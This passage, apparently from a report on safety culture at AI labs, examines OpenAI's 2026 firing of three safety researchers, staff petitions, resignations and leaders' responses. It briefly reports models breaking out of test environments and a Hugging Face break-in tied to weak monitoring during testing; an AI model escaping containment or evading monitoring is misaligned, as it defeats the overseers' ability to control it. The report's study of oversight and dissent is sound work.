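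- Korbak: the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said that nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang: OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it stayed in place. Korbak and colleagues write that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
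- Balesni: in his exit call, he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied having shared the company's intellectual property.

In the letter, the researchers say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it. Balesni had discussed his talks with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from what he shared. They also deny leaking material for an article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's newer models, and point out that the article damaged their own work with other companies.

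OpenAI has described the offense in much the same way throughout. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported that the company said on October 1 that three people had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reported that eight days later OpenAI added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their letter. OpenAI told Huo that the alleged misconduct involved repeated violations and was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator.

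The company also released an internal memo in which a research leader it did not name strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The researchers had asked OpenAI to bring in outside safety auditors as promised, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its staff and outside experts. OpenAI said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

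OpenAI's reason for the dismissals has been consistent but vague. "Mishandled sensitive information" could describe someone who sent a secret design to a stranger or someone who gave an invited investigator one detail too many. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, noted that the company added only that its work required a high degree of trust.

### Weighing the two accounts

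The timing looks suspicious. In September, all three posted regularly on X about the dangers of AI. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10%. Korbak wrote on September 11 that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that it allowed him to say so. OpenAI had fired him by October 1. Koch and colleagues add that the firing came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that called for working with outside evaluators.

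But the three criticized OpenAI so often that firing them on almost any date would have looked suspicious. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the pacing petition, and no report suggests that the company dismissed the other signers. Public criticism alone therefore doesn't explain these firings well. They could still have been retaliation in a narrower sense, if the company objected to how closely the three worked with outsiders or searched for violations among the critics who troubled it most.

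Safety researchers' jobs also make the evidence harder to interpret. They are more likely than other engineers to find problems and to discuss confidential matters with evaluators, so even a company that enforced its secrecy rules fairly would discipline them more often than other staff.

At the end of October, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats on the encrypted app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). If the company had told staff to keep records of their contacts with investigators, using this setting could have broken a rule regardless of what the messages contained. The setting is weaker evidence of a leak, because many security-conscious people use it. If nine in ten leakers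 and six in ten other safety researchers did so, finding it would multiply the odds of a leak by only 1.5. The researchers also can't use the deleted messages to show that they were innocent.

California law may not help them much, because it doesn't generally protect reports to private groups. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, making that point, but Bullock had no firm opinion on the firings because he didn't know what the three had shared. Korbak says he was doing the job OpenAI gave him, so his defense depends mainly on how much his managers had authorized him to say, not on whistleblower law.

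Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman about the firings on October 29. According to Constantin, they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and sent 11 sets of questions to be answered by November 13. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December. It has still not disclosed:

- what information the three shared and who received it. Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.
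- which written rules they broke, and whether those rules existed at the time
- how it came to examine their personal phones
- whether colleagues with similar chats or similar access to email kept their jobs
- whether it suspects them over a board-level memo that somebody reportedly shared. The three say they heard of this only as a rumor and had no chance to respond.

OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence. Detailing the accusations could reveal the secret OpenAI was trying to protect, harm the researchers' reputations and expose it to a lawsuit. An independent reviewer could avoid most of these problems by reading the file and publishing only whether a clear rule existed, whether each person broke it and whether OpenAI had treated others the same way.

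None of the disputed dismissals at Google and OpenAI seems to have had a review of that kind, as a comparison on the last three tests shows:

| | Comparable colleagues | Written process | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | A colleague said reviewers had never judged the literature review in his papers | An email ended her job the same day | None known. Google examined its own handling and did not publish the findings |
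| Mitchell | Unknown | A month's suspension and an internal review | None known |
| Aschenbrenner | He says others shared drafts in the same way | By his account, a formal warning over the memo, then questions from a lawyer | None known |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | They say their conduct was normal, but OpenAI has released no comparison | An internal investigation, with nothing in writing for Korbak | None known, though House members have asked for details |

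Without this evidence, outsiders can't say with any confidence whether OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner or the three researchers for raising concerns. Gebru's case is clearer, since Google said that her own words contributed to her dismissal.

The House members' letter, citing *The New York Times*, also describes two other OpenAI employees who warned executives months before the break-in at Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The danger turned out to be real, and the warning did not prevent the break-in. No report suggests that anyone punished the two employees. Colleagues who heard about them would have more reason to doubt that warning the company was worth the trouble than to fear the company.

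### What would show a chilling effect

In a post that Forlini quotes, Wang put the letter's claim about frightened colleagues more bluntly, telling those who remained that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

This claim is about the people who still work at OpenAI, so it doesn't depend on who is right about the firings. Even if the three seriously abused the company's trust, their colleagues may be frightened if they can't see the evidence. And if OpenAI did retaliate, its staff may still speak up because they are angry or can easily find other jobs. After Google forced out Gebru, more than 2,000 of its employees signed a protest supporting her.

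Under the decision rule, a dismissal can silence people by raising the risk they perceive, even if the real risk stays the same. With the earlier figures, an employee speaks up only if she estimates the risk at below 12.5%, so the firings would silence her if they raised her estimate from 10% to 15%.

The existing evidence of a chilling effect is thin. The three researchers know many people at OpenAI, but they have a stake in the argument, and those most upset by the firings are the most likely to have contacted them. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a chilling effect at OpenAI two years earlier, but he meant the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff over which research on AI risks was appropriate to publish. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills about their fears in November, weeks after the firings, which shows that some people still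 talk. But they spoke anonymously to a reporter, which is also what one would expect from employees who had become afraid to speak openly at work.

OpenAI could look for a chilling effect by counting the objections its staff make under their own names, such as comments on test plans and questions at launch reviews, but simple totals would be misleading. Suppose a safety team raised 30 objections in the quarter before three members were fired and 18 in the quarter after, a fall of 40%. If those three had made six of the 30, the remaining members went from 24 to 18, a fall of 25%. If teams unconnected to the firings also raised 10% fewer objections, perhaps because there were fewer launches, the expected number from the remaining members would be about 22, so fear might explain a shortfall of about four. Losing the three people who raised the other six objections also harms launch reviews,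 even if no one who remains is afraid to speak.

It would be welcome if the firings had stopped employees from sending secret designs to friends at other organizations, which OpenAI says it wanted to deter. An outside survey could distinguish this from a chilling effect by asking staff whether, in the past three months, they had held back a safety concern that they believed they were allowed to share, and from whom. Asking the same question at a lab that hasn't fired anyone, such as Anthropic, would help, because its staff could be just as frightened by the news as OpenAI's, or not at all.

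The clearest sign would probably come from dealings with outside evaluators, since two of the three say they lost their jobs over such contacts. Frontier developers have until December 31 to hire safety auditors, who will want to question staff. If OpenAI hasn't written down by then what its employees may tell auditors, an engineer asked about 140 missing tasks will have to guess whether a frank answer could get her fired.

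## Insider accounts of loyalty and conformity in mission-driven labs

An engineer who isn't afraid of losing her job may still keep quiet about a concern because she believes in her company's mission. Many people joined OpenAI or Anthropic to help make the arrival of advanced AI safe, and they may see an objection that delays a launch as an obstacle to that goal. The theories of groupthink and normative conflict make opposite predictions about whether such devotion makes people less likely to speak up, and insiders' accounts of their own labs partly support both.

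### How a shared mission can discourage objections

A lab can end up with few objectors by hiring people who already agree. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Ivan Vendrov, who joined in late 2022, recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. He said yes, though he couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer. Such a question may deter people who only want to get rich, but it also gets newcomers used to agreeing.

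Employees can have more to lose by objecting when their colleagues are also their friends or housemates. When the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. An engineer who falls out with colleagues in such a close circle could lose her friends and her home even if no manager retaliates. But one household in 2017 is weak evidence about labs with thousands of employees, and there appear to be no figures on how many employees live together now.

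Staff may also believe that a rival would do worse. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in the late summer of 2026, describes this reasoning in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, staff have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He grew disturbed by how strong an argument the company needed before it would risk falling behind.

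Suppose the engineer believes that her own lab would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it led the field, and that its main rival would have a 20% chance. If a delay makes the rival 10 percentage points more likely to take the lead, it adds 0.1 × (20 − 10), or one percentage point, to the overall risk. She should then ask for the delay only if finishing the test would reduce the risk by more than one point. If she put the rival's figure at 12%, that threshold would fall to 0.2 points. Whether she thinks the 140 missing tasks are worth mentioning can therefore depend on her opinion of a company she has never worked for.

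Finally, an employee may fear that managers will stop listening if she objects too often. In the decision rule, objecting to the shortened test was worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 to her. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she will later need to raise a much graver problem, worth 1,000, and that objecting now would make managers two percentage points less likely to act on it. The expected loss from objecting now is 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.02 = 10, which is more than 5, so she waits. Next year's models will be more powerful still, and by the same calculation she will wait again. People who expect AI to become extremely dangerous are especially likely to keep waiting. This behavior is also hard to document, since anyone trying to preserve their influence has a reason not to write about it. The calculation may also be wrong, because an engineer who is right about a small problem could gain influence by raising it.

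### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran a nonprofit that was supposed to put OpenAI's mission above profit. Employees had accepted an obligation that the founding charter "always comes first", according to Fortune (2023). By Monday, nearly all employees had sided with Altman against the board.

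In an open letter, OpenAI employees demanded that every director resign after appointing two new lead independent directors and reinstating Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit after the board removed him as chairman. Otherwise, the signers wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary led by the two men. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone.

OpenAI's staff and board both appealed to the mission in their 2023 dispute. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported that the staff wrote that the directors had "undermined our mission and company". The staff also complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. So an employee devoted to the mission could have taken either side out of loyalty to it.

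Tech Monitor reported 505 signatures on Monday, and by that evening more than 700 of the 770 employees had signed, according to Jones (2023) in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. The count reached 745, or 97%. Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday.

The early signers included Mira Murati, who had just served as interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to fire Altman, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The Irish Times reported that staff had increasingly pressured Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. Anyone who privately agreed with the decision had lost the board's best-known defender inside the company, much like the students in Asch's experiments whose truthful partner joined the majority.

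Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* relays accounts that current and former staff gave Business Insider that December. Some said they had felt pressured to sign, and others called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support him. She had lost her board seat in the affair and so had a stake in that explanation, but the fear would have been reasonable. When 505 people had signed and 265 had not, someone whose name was missing might have been asleep. But once 745 had signed, the other 25 were easy to identify, and Altman, whom they had not supported, was about to become their boss again.

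Many people had reasons to sign that were unrelated to pressure. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* describes employees' "utter incredulity" at the firing and the board's minimal explanation for it. Those who admired Altman, or merely wanted to keep the company from collapsing, had heard almost no reason not to sign. Employees also stood to lose a lot of money. They were in the middle of selling shares at an $86 billion valuation, and Fortune reported that the sale was almost certain to fall through without Altman.

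The 745 signatures don't show how many employees sincerely wanted Altman back. If 600 did, the other 145 signed under pressure or for some other reason, and they made up 85% of the employees who did not sincerely want him back. If 730 did, only 15 signed for other reasons. Conformity probably added names to a letter that most of the staff would have signed anyway, since hundreds signed before a missing name could attract much attention. A secret ballot on the same day would have measured sincere support much better.

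### The departures of February 2026

A researcher left each company on February 9, 2026, and both publicly explained why. Zoë Hitzig had spent two years at OpenAI, where she helped guide safety policies and shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned over its introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* explains that she didn't trust OpenAI to resist exploiting what users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, though she didn't object to advertising itself. This was a dispute about business policy, and neither report mentions colleagues pressing her to agree.

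Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, reprinted his letter to colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic*. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that within the organization "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no example and did not say where the pressures came from. He saw the same failing in himself and in society, so he may have meant competition or haste more than hostility to dissent.

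In the same letter, Sharma praised Anthropic's kindness and its willingness to make difficult decisions. He was especially proud of his recent work on internal transparency. A footnote mentions two documents that explain the pressures in more detail, including one about strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability. Confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. He was evidently able to put his concerns in writing while he worked there, but outsiders can't see how strongly he worded them or what anyone did about them.

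### Welcome criticism and swallowed doubts

Vendrov gives the most detailed account of how someone can fall silent even when nobody forbids him to speak. About a month into the job, he doubted that Anthropic's approach to making models helpful and honest would work for much more capable ones. But he also thought his colleagues were brilliant and the leadership was "very responsive to criticism". He reminded himself that he tended to like his own grand theories too much, and he suppressed his doubts. By mid-December, he felt intuitively that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments, so he resolved to work harder and find stronger evidence.

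Leaders who answer every objection well may be right each time, or they may be better at arguing than a junior employee with a hunch. The engineer with the shortened test would have the same difficulty, because she can't prove the missing tasks matter until somebody runs them.

Two smaller scenes in Vendrov's account suggest that criticizing the company for falling short of its ideals was normal, at least for a founder, while admitting to different ideals was uncomfortable. The day after the company brought in a sushi chef, a co-founder complained on Slack that it set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans. On another occasion, someone remarked at lunch that they were all there because they worried that AI could destroy humanity. A colleague answered that some people just thought the technology was cool, and after an awkward pause the subject changed. This pattern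 is roughly what Packer would expect from strongly committed members.

Several other insiders were able to disagree, including Korbak at OpenAI before his dismissal and the Anthropic staff who publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's criticisms. Calvin French-Owen recalled that at OpenAI, good ideas could come from anyone and researchers started projects without waiting for permission. That freedom does not necessarily extend to holding up someone else's launch, but people used to it may be less timid about trying. Vendrov and Sharma both left Anthropic and had reservations about it, which makes their praise more believable than recruiting material. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, also credits Anthropic with a "relatively strong" safety culture, though he considers it inadequate.

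### Who chooses to talk

People who write about their own lab are unusual. Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic, and he left partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. He then had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and became more confident in his doubts. This may be because he was no longer influenced by his old colleagues or because the new people he talked to influenced him.

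Vendrov warns that he took few notes, held a junior position for a short time and remembers emotional moments best. He also left out anything that would breach the spirit of his confidentiality agreements, so his account is unlikely to include launch decisions or test results, even if he argued about them.

Current employees have different constraints. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he had shown the post to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it, and that he spoke only for himself. He deserves credit for disclosing the review, but readers can't know what he might have written without it.

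Most lab employees don't write insider accounts. After a wave of safety researchers left OpenAI, Fortune (2024) asked whether the dozens still working on safety shared their former colleagues' concerns and, if so, felt able to say so. A few weeks later, in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* judged that most of the remaining staff seemed content. But people stay quiet when they are afraid as well as when they are content, so we can't tell from their silence whether they have concerns.

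A single detailed account can still disprove a sweeping claim. If Vendrov's memory is accurate, Anthropic's leaders did not brush criticism aside in 2022, but not everyone with a serious doubt pressed it. Like the interviews with AI workers, though, such accounts can't show how many people are keeping their doubts to themselves.

### When dissenters leave together

Seven OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, left over the winter of 2020 to 2021 instead of pressing their objections internally, and founded Anthropic. Leaving together spared each of them the loneliness of resigning alone. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part.

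A split like this can narrow the range of views at both companies. In an invented example, 30 of a company's 120 employees are very worried about safety, and ten of those 30 leave to start a rival. The very worried share of the original company's staff falls from 25% to 18%. If the company picks five people at random for a launch review, the chance that at least one is very worried drops from about 76% to 63%. At the new company everyone is very worried, and without their former colleagues, nobody in a review is likely to question the beliefs they all share.

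Anthropic also gave later dissenters somewhere to go. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved there in 2024. So did Todor Markov. Fortune (2025) reported that Markov was one of twelve former OpenAI employees who asked a court in 2025 to hear their view that OpenAI had betrayed the mission that drew them to it. OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to object, as Hirschman would have predicted.

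OpenAI still had safety staff who argued with its leaders for years after the split, and so much has changed since then that the founders' departure probably explains little about who works there now. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, called himself one of its longest-tenured employees when he resigned in October 2026, after only three and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI's method of learning by trial and error guarantees periodic failures. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

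Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and Nolan's sources say it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety first. Newcomers who don't share the founders' beliefs may widen the range of opinion, but they could also outnumber a cautious tester in a launch review.

One of Anthropic's founding beliefs, that OpenAI's leaders can't be trusted, seems to have lasted. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic keeps pushing ahead largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, which gives its staff a lasting reason to think badly of competitors. At such a company, staff might find it hardest to argue that OpenAI deserves more trust, because that would sound like the other side's argument, as in the Israeli experiments on dissent.

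Former Anthropic researcher Zarkesh called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on his open letter. He realized only later that the company's distrust might be making enemies of the people it most needed to influence. He explained that a bias is harder to notice when clever, well-meaning colleagues share it, according to another Chinese report, *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026).

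## Petitions, resignations and how leaders responded

Zarkesh published his criticism of Anthropic after he left. When arguing in private fails, some other employees keep their jobs and sign a petition with colleagues, which makes speaking safer. Others resign and explain why in public, and having resigned makes them easier to believe.

### Safety in numbers and the price of leaving

A company can punish one critic more easily than a thousand. Suppose managers would punish at most five signers of a petition, chosen at random. With the earlier figures, the engineer objects only if her risk is below 12.5%, so she would sign if she expected the petition to get more than 40 signatures, including her own.

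But that assumes her signature has a 10% chance of changing the decision, and the chance is much smaller on a long petition. If the thousandth name raises the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, signing is worth 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005 to her. She should then sign only if her risk is below 0.005/40, or one in 8,000. Long petitions therefore attract people who think signing carries almost no risk, or who want to be on record whatever the effect.

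People who resign lose their jobs and any shares they haven't yet earned, which makes their warnings more likely to be sincere. In an invented lab, 100 employees are alarmed about safety and 400 are not. If employees can warn the public without losing anything, 30 of the alarmed employees do so, and so do 60 of the others, perhaps for attention or to make the product sound powerful. Only a third of the warnings are sincere. If they would lose their jobs for it, perhaps ten alarmed employees and one other give a warning, and 91% of the warnings are sincere. Even then, an outsider learns only that the person believes what she says, and she could still be wrong.

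Some people give up more than others when they resign. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, left in May 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He moved to Anthropic the same year, so he gave up less than someone who leaves the industry.

### The four demands of 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws helped little because those laws cover illegal acts and many AI risks were still legal. Six signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked companies to commit to four principles, which companies have since met to different degrees:

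| Demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested pay for such criticism | Largely met at OpenAI and Anthropic, unclear elsewhere |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization | Partly met. OpenAI and Anthropic accept anonymous reports, but neither channel leads to an independent organization |
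| A culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Partly met. Many employees criticize their companies in public, but since the October firings OpenAI's staff have been less sure of the limits |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Not met. OpenAI treats unauthorized disclosure to the media as misconduct |

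OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate is important, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee. Google declined to comment.

The signers can't take credit for all of this progress. OpenAI had already opened its hotline in April and begun to release former staff from their exit agreements in May, after the articles in Vox. California's law came more than a year after the letter, and how much the letter influenced it is unknown.

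Companies understandably object to the fourth demand because it lets the employee decide that the other routes have failed. An engineer with nine days left might decide this after four days without a reply, when a reply would have come on the fifth. The signers answered that a company could avoid such disclosures by building an internal process that people trust.

### A petition that executives signed

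On July 28, 2026, a much larger group published *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They said each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to slow AI development everywhere at once if necessary.

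The website soon listed 1,171 signers, and the total had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026). The three researchers whom OpenAI later fired counted 394 signers from their company. That would be about 13% of a staff of 3,000, so a missing name attracted no attention, unlike in the final days of the 2023 staff letter supporting Sam Altman.

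Signing also carried little risk because leaders at the labs had signed, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Jared Kaplan, who receives noncompliance reports at Anthropic, signed too. An employee who signed was agreeing with her leaders, so her signature doesn't show whether she would contradict them in a launch review.

The request was mild. Nolan points out that the signers didn't ask any company to slow down at the time, and quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying they didn't want a pause. Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

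Executives went further in September, when Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and Altman backed the plan. Around the end of the month, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model after it failed the company's safety tests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

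It is hard to tell how much the petition influenced these executives, several of whom had signed it. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only days before the petition appeared, and Anthropic announced that its models had also broken out of test environments. These incidents could have persuaded both staff and leaders.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence.

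Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't claim it was fake. In Coxon's account, researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems, and that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

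Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that the whistleblower gave up his equity by leaving after four months, because Anthropic employees must stay for six before any equity vests. He said he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which could benefit if Anthropic suffered, but he had accused both companies and said he was leaving the industry.

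In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race might lead the company to "skip steps in the oversight process" in the future. An investigation of past launches could neither confirm nor refute this prediction. The engineer's claim is easier to check, because she has seen colleagues cut a particular test short and someone could run the other 140 tasks. Coxon's short stay also limits what he could have seen of Anthropic's launches, although it matters less for his description of the race, which he had watched from two companies.

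Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Jacob Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote publicly that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system aligned with human values. Two other researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

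Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) describes messages that *The New York Times* saw in an internal group chat. One employee wrote that Coxon had said publicly what they had all been saying. Another was glad he had taken the discussion outside. About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google also told the *Times* that AI workers had been organizing through encrypted chats and private dinners, and that some had urged executives to pause development.

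The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post within five days, compared with six million for Leike's resignation in 2024. paddo attributes the difference to the current employees who confirmed what Coxon wrote, and cites Zvi Mowshowitz's description of the episode as a "preference cascade", in which people who have hidden an opinion reveal it once they see others do so, much as in Granovetter's threshold model. If the chat messages are representative, though, many Anthropic employees had been keeping their opinion from the public but not from each other. The employees' replies may also not explain the size of the audience, since *The Wall Street Journal* had an interview with Coxon ready 18 minutes before he posted.

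On September 13, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In his essay, published the day before, he had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concluded that Amodei agreed about the danger, offered nearly the opposite remedy and changed nothing. That was a fair description of the first week, but in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause fell well short of the ban Coxon had suggested.

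### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He had directed the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. Through this work, he had seen much more of OpenAI's launches than Coxon had of Anthropic's.

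Robinson wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes too little care. He did not accuse anyone of misconduct. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, adds that he could not recall a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or running a reactor without a meltdown. He also thought OpenAI's staff were too busy to consider major changes, and that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

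The haste he complained about is also a problem for internal reporting. A company can forbid retaliation, answer every message and still leave its reviewers no time to act on what they learn. If the engineer's test needs 12 more days and the launch is in nine, a manager who agrees with her still has to delay the launch or go ahead without the results.

Robinson told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's "culture is broken". He resigned in the same week that the company fired three safety researchers, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events. According to the Chinese account, he was still advertising on September 10 for an editor to join his safety transparency work. He may have decided quickly, or kept doing his job while he considered leaving.

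### How leaders have responded

Leaders have agreed with critics and changed a policy, agreed without changing course, explained their position, ignored the criticism or punished the critic. They often respond more than once, as Amodei did.

In the clearest recent example of a leader changing course, OpenAI president Greg Brockman dropped a $25 million political donation. Researchers had criticized the group that would have received it, so their criticism is a plausible cause. Dropping the donation was also an easy concession for the company, since no product depended on it.

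According to Curi, researchers and other employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work more closely with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson said its policy positions depended mainly on how quickly the technology was advancing. Sources close to the companies said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. All three explanations could be partly true.

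Sometimes leaders agree and then deliver less than they promised. In September, after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed people in the field, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On November 16, the company announced a pilot program with staff from four outside organizations. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is narrow. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and only two of the organizations seem to have permission to talk to employees.

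Apollo Research, one of the four, described a further limit. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An unapproved engineer could not tell them about 140 missing tasks without OpenAI finding out. Employees on the approved list at least know that they may talk to the assessors. A clear rule of that kind could have helped Tomek Korbak, who says he lost his job over his communication with METR.

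OpenAI told NPR that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. The program may improve, but for now it is better suited to checking OpenAI's safety claims than to finding out what worried employees would say in private.

In reply to Robinson, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure that models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures relate to some of the failures he described, but they don't address his argument that the company was in too much of a hurry. A fuller reply would have covered how OpenAI sets launch dates and how often safety concerns have changed them.

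Ignoring a concern is the hardest response to document, because unanswered messages rarely become public. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked in 2024 about Daniel Kokotajlo's claim of a chilling effect, but that doesn't show that executives ignored the same complaint from staff. The *Times* report on employees who urged a pause also leaves unclear how those executives replied.

Even when a company appears to have punished employees for speaking up, it is hard to prove. OpenAI denies that it fired the three researchers in October for raising concerns. Timnit Gebru's case at Google in 2020 is still better documented, because Google itself cited her email to colleagues.

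These categories describe what a company did, not whether it was right. A leader responds well by rejecting a bad argument and explaining why, and badly by giving in to a popular but mistaken demand.

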